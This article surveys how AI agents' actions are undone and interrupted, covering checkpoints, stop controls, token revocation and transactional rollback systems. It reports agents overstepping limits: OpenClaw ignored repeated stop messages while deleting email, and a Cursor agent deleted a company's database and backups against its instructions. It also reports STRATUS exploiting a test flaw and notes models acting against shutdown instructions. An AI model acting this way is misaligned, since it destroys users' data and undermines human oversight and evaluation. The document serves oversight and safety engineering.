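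Patil and colleagues acknowledge that feedback on an agent's actions can arrive after other work has built on a mistake, which weakens the case for checking afterwards. They also accept that checking the process may be better for some work, such as an audit report. Their paper describes a design but does not measure how often the undo commands work or how many mistakes users catch.

### STRATUS: undo any repair that makes things worse

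In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of undo on agents that repair cloud services, the networks of programs behind websites and apps. One agent detects a failure, a second diagnoses it and a third attempts a repair. A fourth reverses the repair if it doesn't help.

STRATUS scores the condition of the service before and after each repair:

severity = w<sub>1</sub> × alerts + w<sub>2</sub> × broken service commitments + w<sub>3</sub> × unhealthy machines

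The weights w are positive numbers that set how much each problem counts. A complete crash has infinite severity. Each repair is a transaction of at most 20 commands, and STRATUS commits it only if severity is no higher at the end than at the start. Otherwise the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the most recent.

In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 while programs are switched off, then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. In another, a faulty program version raises severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS restores the earlier state. If every undo is exact, the service can never be worse after a transaction than when the agents first detected the failure.

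This guarantee does not apply while a transaction is in progress. Chen and colleagues call the intermediate states "hidden" because the other agents do not see them, but customers of a live service would experience the rise to 30 until the undo finished.

The undo must also restore the earlier state exactly. STRATUS blocks commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, for example by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. It runs on Kubernetes, where operators describe the setup they want and the software creates it, so restoring an old description restores most of the setup. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo remains difficult for data inside applications and effects on outside services.

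The severity score can also miss damage. If an agent corrupts an archive that no program is reading, no alert goes off and STRATUS commits the change.

The researchers tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark of simulated cloud failures, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also ran it with retries or undo removed.

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
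|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 s | $0.16 |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s | $0.93 |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 s | $0.88 |

Retries without undo solved only one more problem, because each new attempt started with the damage left by the last one. With undo, every attempt started from the original failure. The best competing agent solved 6 of the 13 problems in an average of 223 seconds, so STRATUS solved more but left services broken for longer. Even with undo, STRATUS solved only 3 of the 13 when it used the smaller GPT-4o-mini model.

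STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems on a second benchmark, ITBench, whose own agent had a success rate of about 9%. But in eight ITBench problems, STRATUS exploited a flaw in the test. Restarting a failed program removed the fault because the software that introduced it no longer recognised the program, whereas a real configuration error would remain after a restart. The AIOpsLab comparison is therefore better evidence for undo, although 13 problems is a small sample.

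Later work has overtaken both systems. Researchers built more general transaction systems for agents in 2026, and the success rates for STRATUS are out of date because current models are far more capable than GPT-4o. In cloud repair, *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) adds a check before any repair runs. Its agents can propose only repairs made up of seven permitted kinds of action. A separate program validates each proposal and returns a reason for any rejection, and the planning agent has up to three attempts. This check can block a harmful repair that STRATUS would have run and then reversed.

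The principle behind STRATUS, that agents' actions should be reversible, has outlasted its results. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, a November 2026 review, still cites STRATUS for this practice. It also finds that the evidence for this and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, with very little from agent applications in live use.

### What coding agents save

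Companies that make coding agents adopted a simpler kind of undo, in which the software saves copies of files as the agent works. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, creates a checkpoint at every user prompt and copies each file before its editing tools change it. When the user rewinds to a checkpoint, Claude Code restores the changed files and deletes any it created. It keeps copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

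Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, copies the whole project into a hidden Git repository before an approved tool changes a file, according to Google's *Checkpointing*. The feature is off by default. After a restore, Gemini CLI proposes the original tool call again so the user can run it, change it or ignore it. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes a similar feature that also uses a hidden repository but is on by default. Replit's system is unusual because it includes databases, according to *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*.

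| Coding agent | When it saves | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | At each user prompt | Files its editing tools change, and the conversation |
| Gemini CLI | Before an approved tool changes files | All project files, the conversation and the tool call |
| Cline | Whenever it changes a file or runs a command | Project files |
| Replit | Automatically during the agent's work | Project files, the conversation and connected databases |

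Claude Code does not track changes made by shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, so rewinding will not restore a folder that the agent deleted with one. However, if an editing tool had already changed a file in the main conversation, Claude Code has a copy and can restore the file even if a shell command altered it later, according to Anthropic's *File checkpointing*. Rewinding also does not undo most edits by *subagents*, additional agents that the main one starts for part of a task.

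Copying the whole project avoids some of these gaps, because the copy captures changes to its files no matter which tool made them. But it does not include files elsewhere on the computer, a limitation that the documentation for Kiro, another coding agent, lists for its checkpoints.

Restoring a copy of some files also cannot reverse what an agent does to another company's computers. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states that actions affecting databases, web services and deployments "can't be checkpointed". Users have to control those actions in advance through permission settings, for example by making the agent ask before it runs a shell command.

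### When the files come back and the database does not

Conductor's *How we built checkpointing* describes an agent that writes code and prepares a *migration*, a change to the structure of a database. After the user rewinds, the code returns to its earlier version but the migration remains. Conductor sells a competing tool and has reason to choose an unflattering example, but Anthropic's documentation confirms such gaps.

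Suppose a bakery's website stores each customer's name in a database column called "full name". The owner asks Claude Code to store first and last names separately. The agent edits the website's code with its editing tools. It then runs a shell command that creates two new columns, fills them with the first and last word of each name, and deletes the old column.

The owner notices that Maria del Carmen Ruiz has become Maria Ruiz, and rewinds.

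| | Before the task | After the agent's changes | After rewinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code looks for | Full name | First and last name | Full name |
| Database contains | Full name | First and last name | First and last name |
| Customer page | Works | Works, but some names are wrong | Fails for everyone |

Rewinding has made the problem worse because the owner has undone only one of the two parts of the agent's task. The old code refers to a column that no longer exists, so the page fails even for customers whose names were correct.

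The owner could recreate the old column by joining the first and last names. That would repair "Anna Smith", but the middle of Maria's name is gone. A database backup from that morning would contain it, but restoring the whole backup would erase every order placed since.

On Replit, the owner could restore the database along with the code, but only by selecting "Database" under the additional rollback options, according to Replit's instructions. Forgetting this would produce the same mismatch. Replit also lets users restore a live database to a specific point in time. Restoring it to just before the migration would save the morning's orders, but not any that arrived after it.

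The agent could have avoided most of this by leaving the old column in place until the owner had checked the new page. Rewinding the code would then have been enough, except for customers who had registered in the meantime. Microsoft's advice to leave irreversible steps until last applies here too.

What the owner chooses to rewind also affects the agent's next attempt. Claude Code can restore the files, the conversation or both. If the owner restores only the files, the conversation still describes edits that no longer exist. If the owner restores both, the conversation no longer contains the command that deleted the column. An agent asked to repair the failing page would then have to discover that the column is missing, unless the owner mentions it.

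## Interrupting an AI agent while it runs

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted that an AI agent had started deleting her email and that she could not stop it from her phone. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Yue had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she approved.

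The software developer Willison (2026) republished Yue's screenshots. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands. She then ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent. The deletions ended only when she killed all the processes there, according to a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

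The same instruction had worked on Yue's small test inbox. She said her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software shortens a long conversation to make room for more text. Compaction removed her instruction to wait.

Compaction explains why the agent began deleting, but not why the later messages failed to stop it. One possible reason is a loop, since the agent's commands included a note to "keep looping until we clear everything old". If a single command repeats a deletion many times, the model does not run again until the command ends, so a message to the model has no effect until then.

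### Stop messages and enforced stops

A stop message, such as the code freeze Jason Lemkin ordered on Replit, works only if the model receives it in time and follows it. An enforced stop comes from another program, which might kill the agent's process or block its access to a mailbox.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents with AI agents, found other cases like these. Among the less autonomous agents, the most common reason an intervention failed was that the agent carried on, or went further, after receiving the user's objection. The more autonomous agents often returned control only after a consequential action had begun or finished. Some tests have also found models acting against shutdown instructions, so a stop cannot rely on the model's cooperation.

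A chat message can trigger an enforced stop if ordinary code checks it before the model reads it. The day after Yue's post, a test version of OpenClaw added "stop openclaw", "please stop", "do not do that" and similar phrases to the list of messages that halt the agent, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The notes do not mention Yue, but her message at 6:01 would have stopped the agent under the new rules.

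The agent halts only if the phrase is the whole message, so a request such as "stop showing me newsletters" doesn't halt it. But a frightened user may not type one of the listed phrases. Yue's message at 6:02, "Stop don't do anything", is not among the examples in the release notes. An emergency stop button avoids this problem because the user doesn't have to choose any words.

### What each stop leaves running

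An enforced stop can act at several layers of an agent's software, and work in the layers below may continue.

| What the operator stops | What can continue |
|---|---|
| Text generation | The agent loop, which may call the model again |
| Agent loop | A tool call that is already running |
| Tool call | Other programs that the tool started |
| Programs on the agent's computer | Jobs on remote servers |
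| Remote jobs | Scheduled tasks that start new jobs |
| Scheduled tasks | Sub-agents that are already working |
| Sub-agents | Any other program that has the agent's credentials |
| Credentials | Actions that a service has already accepted |

Stopping text generation does the least harm, because the model has not yet acted. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes NightWatch, a program that monitors the screen while an agent decides where to click. In one test, an agent playing a colour-matching game chose a cyan square but needed 5.8 seconds to produce the click. By then the squares had moved and the click would have hit an orange one, so NightWatch discarded it. In another test, NightWatch cancelled the model's reasoning because a new alarm had appeared on the screen, and the agent started again from the current screen.

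Ending the agent loop prevents the next tool call but does not stop one that is already running. The tool may also have started other programs. According to Anthropic's *Keyboard shortcuts*, Claude Code can run a command in the background while the user gives it new instructions, and it ends such commands when the user exits. Software without this cleanup can leave such programs running.

Killing every process on a computer, as Yue did, stops all of these programs at once, but it does not stop a job on someone else's server. If an agent has asked a cloud provider to copy a large database, the copying continues after the agent's computer is off. The operator has to cancel the job with the provider, and needs a record of it that survived the shutdown.

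A scheduled task may start after everyone believes the agent has stopped. Closing the app for Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, only postpones a scheduled task. According to an announcement that Willison quotes, Cowork skips the task if the computer is asleep or the app is closed, then runs it automatically once the app is open again.

Sub-agents may also need a separate stop. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code has a keyboard shortcut that kills all background sub-agents in a session when the user presses it twice within three seconds. The second press guards against accidental stops but makes the shortcut slightly harder to use in an emergency.

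OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* explains that typing /stop in the chat now ends the current work, clears the queue and cancels the active sub-agents, including any that those sub-agents started. OpenClaw then reports how many it stopped and how many it failed to stop. Commands that the agent deliberately started as independent background jobs keep running.

An explicit stop with this command is final, but OpenClaw can resume sub-agents that a restart interrupted. A user who turned the program off to halt its work, then back on to inspect the damage, could set the same work going again.

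### Actions that slip past a pause or cancellation

Khan tested the stop controls in six open-source frameworks for building agents. In the main tests, Khan replaced the language model with small fixed programs, so any failure came from the framework.

Five of the frameworks can pause before a tool call until a person approves it. In all five, other tool calls in the same step went ahead during the pause. For example, a customer service agent might decide to issue a refund, which needs a manager's approval, and to email the customer that the money is on its way. The email goes out before the framework can accept the manager's decision, so even an immediate rejection of the refund would not stop it.

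Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, one of the frameworks. All 577 actions that ran in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause, while none of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did. A developer could therefore avoid the problem in LangGraph by putting the approval in its own step.

How often this matters depends on how often a model requests several tool calls at once. On ten tasks that Khan wrote to make such requests possible, GPT-4o combined an action needing approval with another call in 14% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. In a more natural customer service benchmark, the models made changes one at a time, so the gap did not appear. These rates come from older models and may not apply to current ones, but the flaw in the frameworks does not depend on the model.

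Cancellation also failed when a tool ran on a separate thread. All five Python frameworks reported that the run had ended, but the tool went on to complete its action. Cooperative cancellation has this weakness because a tool that never checks for a stop request cannot respond to one. Tools that Python could interrupt stopped properly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them.

The CrewAI framework reported that a tool had exceeded its time limit only after the tool had finished and its action had taken effect. OpenAI's Agents SDK instead rejected time limits on tools it could not interrupt. Rejecting the limit is safer because the developer learns before the agent is in use that the limit would not work.

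Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every action must pass through before it takes effect. It holds actions during a pause and rejects any that arrive after a cancellation. It blocked all the failures in the tests and added about 1 millisecond to each change an agent made. It cannot block a tool that has another route to the outside world, so developers have to close every such route.

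### What the protocols require

An agent often uses tools or other agents that belong to different companies, and stopping it then depends on the rules their software follows. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent's software, called the client, sends requests to a server that runs the tool.

In the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, described in *Cancellation* (2026), a client cancels a request by closing the connection on which it expects the answer or, if the tool runs as a local program, by sending a cancellation notice. The protocol strongly recommends, but does not require, that the server then stop working on the request, free its resources and send no response. A server may ignore the notice if it does not recognise the request, has already finished it or cannot cancel it.

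MCP also recommends a time limit for every request. The client may restart the clock when the server reports progress, but it should still enforce a maximum total time so that a faulty server cannot keep a request open forever.

The client receives no confirmation that the work has stopped, and it should ignore any response that arrives after it has cancelled, so the agent may not learn that an action was completed. For example, an agent might cancel a $300 payment just after the server has made it. If the client discards the receipt and the agent later tries again, the customer pays twice unless the payment is idempotent.

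For longer jobs, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can answer a tool call with a task number and keep working while the client checks on its progress. *Tasks*, a draft extension to MCP, has a separate cancel request for these jobs. The server must acknowledge the request but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as "working" after the acknowledgement, and may end as "completed".

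The extension lets a client delete its record of a task as soon as it has sent the cancellation. This saves effort when nobody needs the result. If the task makes a payment or deletes something, the client should keep checking until the server reports how the task ended.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard that lets agents, including those from different companies, give work to one another. According to the A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the agents do not need access to each other's internal workings. An agent that requests a stop therefore has to rely on what the other agent reports. The documentation for one A2A library, pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, warns that cancellation may fail because the task has finished or does not support it. Google Cloud's *Method* tells developers to expect no more updates about a cancelled task "if supported", but a lack of updates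 does not prove that the work has stopped.

The Agent Client Protocol connects code editors to coding agents. When one side asks the other to cancel a request, it can find out whether the request was cancelled by waiting for the reply. According to the protocol's documentation, the reply either indicates that the request was cancelled or contains the normal result.

### How long a revoked token keeps working

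An operator who cannot rely on the receiver to cancel can withdraw the agent's access instead. Agents usually reach a service with an *access token*, a pass that expires after a set time. Many services check only the token's signature and expiry date, without contacting the company that issued it. This makes each request faster, but a revoked token still works at these services until it expires.

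According to Microsoft's documentation, access tokens from Entra, its identity service, last between 60 and 90 minutes by default, 75 on average. If an operator disabled an agent's account just after it received a 75-minute token, an agent sending 2 emails a second could send 9,000 more before the token expired.

To shorten this delay, Microsoft offers *continuous access evaluation*. Entra notifies a service of events such as a disabled account, and the service rejects the token before it expires. Microsoft warns that the notice can take up to 15 minutes to arrive, enough time to send 1,800 emails at the same rate. Tokens in these sessions can last up to 28 hours, because the service no longer relies on a short expiry time. The delay is shorter only if both the service and the software calling it support continuous access evaluation.

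If an operator keeps the tokens in a separate program that makes requests on the agent's behalf, that program can block the agent's requests immediately, without waiting for the tokens to expire. The agent must not have access to the tokens, because it could copy them into a script or pass them to a sub-agent.

Withdrawing access can also leave a task half done. An agent that has booked a flight needs its credentials to cancel the booking. The operator may therefore want to block new bookings but allow cancellations, or have another program with its own access clean up.

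### RETIRE: revoke first, clean up later

Even text generation takes time to stop. When a user changes an instruction while a model is working, the server normally aborts the old request and starts a new one. In 18 trials by Zhang and colleagues, 170 fragments of outdated text still reached the receiving program after the abort.

Their system, RETIRE, which NVIDIA researchers published in October 2026, gives each run a version number and attaches it to everything the run produces. An interruption then has five steps:

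1. The server raises the version number and rejects all further output with the old one.
2. It stops launching old work and ends running calculations at the next safe point.
3. It identifies which results from the old run the new one can reuse, such as its processing of a long document that both need.
4. It starts the new run.
5. It frees the rest of the old run's memory once the last old calculation has ended.

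In one test with a long input, the time needed to close off the old work fell from 3.2 seconds to 0.13.

For a single interruption, RETIRE shortened the wait for the first new output from 1,127 to 951 milliseconds, a median reduction of 17%. A user would hardly notice this. The difference was much larger when interruptions came in quick succession. Zhang and colleagues replayed the timing of the busiest two minutes from a month of a coding agent's records. Those two minutes contained 24 of the month's 751 interruptions.

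| | Ordinary abort | RETIRE |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments of outdated text delivered | 40,499 | 0 |
| Final runs that produced output | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Useful fragments per second | 9.8 | 54.0 |
| Time to finish cleaning up | Over 180 s | 0.001 s |

With ordinary aborts, up to 22 abandoned runs competed with the current ones for the same processors. An impatient user who repeatedly corrected an agent would therefore have slowed its response to each correction. The busiest two minutes of a month are an extreme case, but RETIRE slowed text generation by only about 1% when nobody interrupted.

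RETIRE controls only the server that runs the model. The agent's own software is still responsible for external actions.

### Interventions short of a full stop

Stopping an agent completely is often unnecessary. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a control system with six other responses. The examples here involve a hypothetical agent about to refund a customer $900.

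| Intervention | Example |
|---|---|
| Pause | Halt the agent before it issues the refund |
| Escalate | Ask a manager to decide |
| Narrow | Remove the agent's permission to issue refunds, but let it keep answering questions |
| Modify | Change the amount to $90, if the agent added a zero |
| Defer | Hold the refund until the returned goods arrive |
| Rollback | Reverse a refund that has already gone through |

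The system can intervene at seven points in an agent's work, from when the agent forms a plan to the final record of what it did. The "reasoning plane" makes each decision, and four other planes carry it out. These four are the network, identity, endpoint and data controls that companies already have. An action goes ahead only if every applicable control confirms, so a broken control blocks the action.

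Whether an action is allowed can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Sending a file to an outside address might be acceptable, but forbidden once the agent has read confidential documents. When an agent delegates work to a sub-agent, it passes on only part of its authority, which limits the damage if the sub-agent keeps running after a stop.

Tallam's test program made each decision in less than 10 microseconds, so the checks would add almost nothing to the stop latency. That figure covers only the decision, and asking a manager could take hours. Tallam leaves testing the whole system with live agents to future work.

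### When people interrupt, and what they miss

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it act without asking permission more often, in over 40% of sessions compared with about 20% for new users.

These figures would make sense if people, as they gain experience, stop approving each action and instead watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. This saves effort but makes interruption more important, because the agent no longer waits for approval before it acts. The rates do not measure how many mistakes users noticed too late or missed entirely. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would require more interruptions.

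People interrupt agents for reasons other than errors. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that some users realised what they wanted only when they saw the agent do something else. For example, a user might ask for toothpaste and mention the brand only after the agent picks the wrong one. Others took over before a step they could not undo, particularly if earlier mistakes had forced them to repeat the task. A pause is more useful than an abort in such cases, because the user wants the agent to continue with a correction.

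Controlled studies suggest that watching an agent is an unreliable way to catch its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Microsoft researchers found that people missed small but important mistakes in the long reports of an agent that operates a computer. When the researchers gave people a clearer display, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate at judging whether the agent had done the task correctly. The added confidence could make people less likely to interrupt when they should.

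*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which drew on interviews and other preliminary work with 12 people, found that users could describe lapses in their supervision afterwards but might not recognise one as it happened. The operator in Uber's test car had a similar role, watching a system that usually worked.

It is also hard to know when it is worth interrupting an agent, since agents sometimes correct themselves. *When to Intervene?* (2026) collected 1,403 errors by agents working in browsers and office programs, and recorded when each error began, when the agent visibly recognised it and whether the agent recovered. Developers could use such data to design monitors that wait when an agent is likely to recover. Waiting is reasonable if the agent has misplaced a spreadsheet formula, but not if its next step would delete the only copy of a file.

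A user who decides to interrupt an agent also has to know how to stop it. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, examined the public documentation of 30 agents and found no stop control for Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx or automations built with n8n. They may have an undocumented one, but a user in Yue's position would have to find it while the agent was still deleting email. On some business platforms, the only documented options were to stop every agent or withdraw the agent from use, so a company could not halt one faulty task without interrupting others that were working properly.

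## Transactions and faulty restores in AI agents, 2026

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works relevant to agents that carry information from one task to the next. It finds more research on storing and retrieving that information than on correcting or undoing it, and calls rollback "the rarest capability". It also covers commitments an agent has made outside its own software, such as a half-completed purchase. Several research groups built rollback systems for agents in 2026, while others found that restoring an agent can itself do damage.

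### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by how far anyone can undo them.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Has an exact opposite | Creating a file, then deleting it |
| Compensable | Has no exact opposite, but a new action can make the result acceptable | Booking a ticket, then cancelling it for a fee |
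| Irreversible | Nothing can make the result acceptable at a reasonable cost | Deleting the only copy of some data |

Their use of "idempotent" is narrower than the usual one, which also covers repeatable changes such as marking a booking as cancelled.

The classes determine what happens when a user changes their mind halfway through a task. Suppose an agent has drawn up a guest list, booked a restaurant and paid a non-refundable deposit, and the user now wants a barbecue in the park. The guest list is still useful and the agent can cancel the restaurant for a fee, but even a more capable model could not recover the deposit. Zhai and colleagues conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". Their proof follows almost directly from the definitions, so it reveals little more about agents than the definitions do. It is useful in practice because it directs developers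 towards the tools. They can add a cancellation function, for example, or put irreversible steps last.

Zhai and colleagues also propose a rule for how far an agent should roll back. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction and returns to the point just before it. It keeps everything done before that point, undoes or compensates for what followed, and makes a new plan.

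They tested the rule with the model DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools. Another model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to a changed instruction | Quality | Completed steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Follow it from now on, but undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Roll back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |

Rolling back to the conflict gave about the same quality as starting again and discarded far less work, but it did not save computing because the model processed about 17% more text. The test conditions also favored this rule. The agent discarded less than one step on average, which suggests that the conflicting action was usually its most recent one. If the user had changed the instruction ten steps later, the agent would have had more to undo.

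### The backups that went with the database

A deleted database can be restored if a backup survives. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies.

An AI agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway, although its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone asked for them. The volume held the company's live database and its backups.

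The agent deleted PocketOS's database and its backups in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Railway's interface let a single call erase a volume and its backups without confirmation, and the agent had an access token with broad permissions. PocketOS had a separate test environment, a precaution Replit introduced after its own agent deleted a customer's data, but the token worked in both test and production.

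Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand. An article reproduced by the AI Incident Database (2026) credits Railway with the happy ending.

A backup does not protect against an agent that has permission to delete it. If PocketOS had kept a copy under a separate account, it could have restored everything up to the time of that copy. Railway could also have kept deleted volumes for a day before erasing them. No operator could be expected to notice and stop a nine-second deletion, but a day's delay would have given PocketOS time to cancel it.

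### Atomix: delay what cannot be undone

Jim Gray's solution for cash machines in 1981 was to hold back irreversible actions until the transaction commits. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, apply it to agents' tool calls. Their system works as follows:

1. A developer writes an adapter for each tool, about 17 lines of code, which specifies what data the tool touches and whether its effects can be undone.
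2. When the agent starts a piece of work, Atomix opens a transaction and tags its tool calls with a number that fixes their place in the order of events.
3. Atomix carries out reversible actions immediately, because the agent may need their results. It holds back irreversible actions, and others that can wait, and tells the agent that they are in a queue.
4. Once every tool call has finished, Atomix seals the transaction, and the agent can add nothing more to it.
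5. Atomix waits until no earlier transaction can still affect the same data.
6. It then commits, which releases the held actions and makes the others final. If something has gone wrong, it discards the held actions and compensates for the completed ones in reverse order.

If an agent books a flight and a hotel but then finds no rental car, Atomix cancels both bookings, possibly for a fee, as a saga would. Unlike a saga, Atomix holds back the confirmation emails, so it can discard them unsent.

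The numbers matter when several agents work at once. If one agent is cancelling an order while another changes that order's delivery address, the second transaction must wait for the first to finish. If the first transaction has changed data that the second relied on, Atomix aborts the second so that its agent can try again. Agents working on different orders do not have to wait for each other.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix with GPT-4.1 on simulated customer service tasks for a shop and made 30% of tool calls fail. At that rate, a task with ten calls has a 3% chance of avoiding every fault. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving duplicates or unfinished changes. Replaying the work from a checkpoint completed 16, so Atomix had no clear advantage over it in this test. Most other methods completed at most two.

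The difference appeared in a second test, which gave each method 500 emails that it should not send because the task had failed or the agent had dropped the plan.

| Method | Unwanted emails sent |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Compensation afterwards | 400 |
| Replay from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with email wrongly classified | 300 |

All the methods delivered the 500 emails they were supposed to send. Like Atomix, two other methods sent no unwanted emails, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code per tool. The last row of the table shows how much Atomix depends on the developer's classification. A mistake in that classification removes the protection and may go unnoticed until a task fails.

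Like Gray's method, Atomix cannot hold back an action whose result the agent needs immediately. It also cannot guarantee that two irreversible actions both happen. If it releases a payment and the email that should follow fails repeatedly, the payment stands, and Atomix can only record which of the two went out.

### Robust Agent Compensation: keep a log and work backwards

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that developers can add to an existing agent without changing its code. It logs every tool call and looks for each tool's opposite, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". The developer can supply these pairs, or the tool's own description can include them. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to find them.

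When a tool call fails, RAC first retries it if the fault looks temporary. It then asks a model for another tool that could do the job. If that fails too, it compensates for all the logged actions, starting with those that depend on others, and gives the agent a summary. For example, if an agent changes a customer's flight but then fails to change the hotel, RAC reverses the flight change and tells the agent, which can then see that it should not charge a change fee.

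The researchers compared RAC with SagaLLM, in which a language model plans the task and its compensations in advance, then makes a new plan when something unexpected happens. They ran three problems three times each, all with failures that the instructions did not mention. In two, machines broke down temporarily or permanently during a scheduling task. In the third, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the last booking always failed.

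| Method | Successful runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successful runs, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Agent with recovery instructions in its prompt | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SagaLLM | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| RAC | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

SagaLLM could get stuck making new plans. With its limits removed on one problem, it went through ten rounds of planning and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. RAC responds only to failures that have happened, so it doesn't need to plan for ones that haven't.

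The evidence that RAC is better than simpler methods is weaker. With GPT-5.4, an agent with recovery instructions in its prompt did as well as RAC, although nine runs are too few to be conclusive. An ordinary agent solved all five planning problems whose instructions mentioned the possible failures, about as fast as RAC. Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could run it, so the original might have performed differently.

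If RAC finds no tool that undoes a given tool's action, it treats that tool as having no side effects. This is correct for a tool that fetches a weather forecast but wrong for one that sends email, so RAC would leave a sent email uncorrected. A safer default would be to treat such a tool as irreversible and ask a person.

### What an agent should remember after a rewind

Atomix and RAC undo actions one by one. Restoring a checkpoint is simpler if the work is mainly in files, but the restored agent may make the same mistake again. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent carry a note back to the checkpoint.

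AgentRewind saves the agent's conversation and project files before each decision the model makes. If the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a summary of what it tried and learned. AgentRewind then restores the files and conversation from that checkpoint and adds the summary.

In one test, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue its image files, six of which were deliberately broken for testing. The agent ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files with valid ones. An agent that could not rewind tried to recreate the broken files and got their contents wrong. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point just before the mistake, kept its repairs to the library, and used the correct setting.

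The researchers tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks using GPT-5.4, then removed one part at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| Without the summary | 51.2% |

Rewinding the conversation but not the files was worse than not rewinding either, because it left the agent working from a conversation that no longer matched its files. A similar mismatch broke the bakery's customer page when its code was rewound without its database.

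The agents also had help that many users would not provide, because a program identified the first unmet requirement each time an agent submitted its work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks designed by other researchers, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, are stricter about what the agent may remember. Suppose an agent in a text game takes a key from a drawer, goes the wrong way and returns to a checkpoint from before it opened the drawer. "The key is in the drawer" is still useful, but "I have the key" is now false. Their system keeps four kinds of information:

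- the goal of the task
- facts about how the environment works
- what earlier attempts achieved, recorded as history
- why the latest attempt failed

It leaves out any description of the agent's current situation, which must come from the restored checkpoint. The agent can request a rollback, but a separate reviewer, which uses the same model, decides whether to grant it. The reviewer also checks progress at intervals in case the agent has not noticed a problem. If the reviewer approves a rollback, another step looks for the latest checkpoint at which the cause of the failure is absent.

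Across three models, this raised the average success rate by 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points over the best competing method. On a set of simulated science experiments, the full system succeeded in 76.8% of tasks, compared with 69.4% when it kept no memory and 70.5% when it kept the memory but restored nothing. With the strongest model, however, a method that only takes notes did slightly better than the full system on GAIA, a set of research questions that require tools. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to a limit of 24 steps, which left few steps to continue after a rollback.

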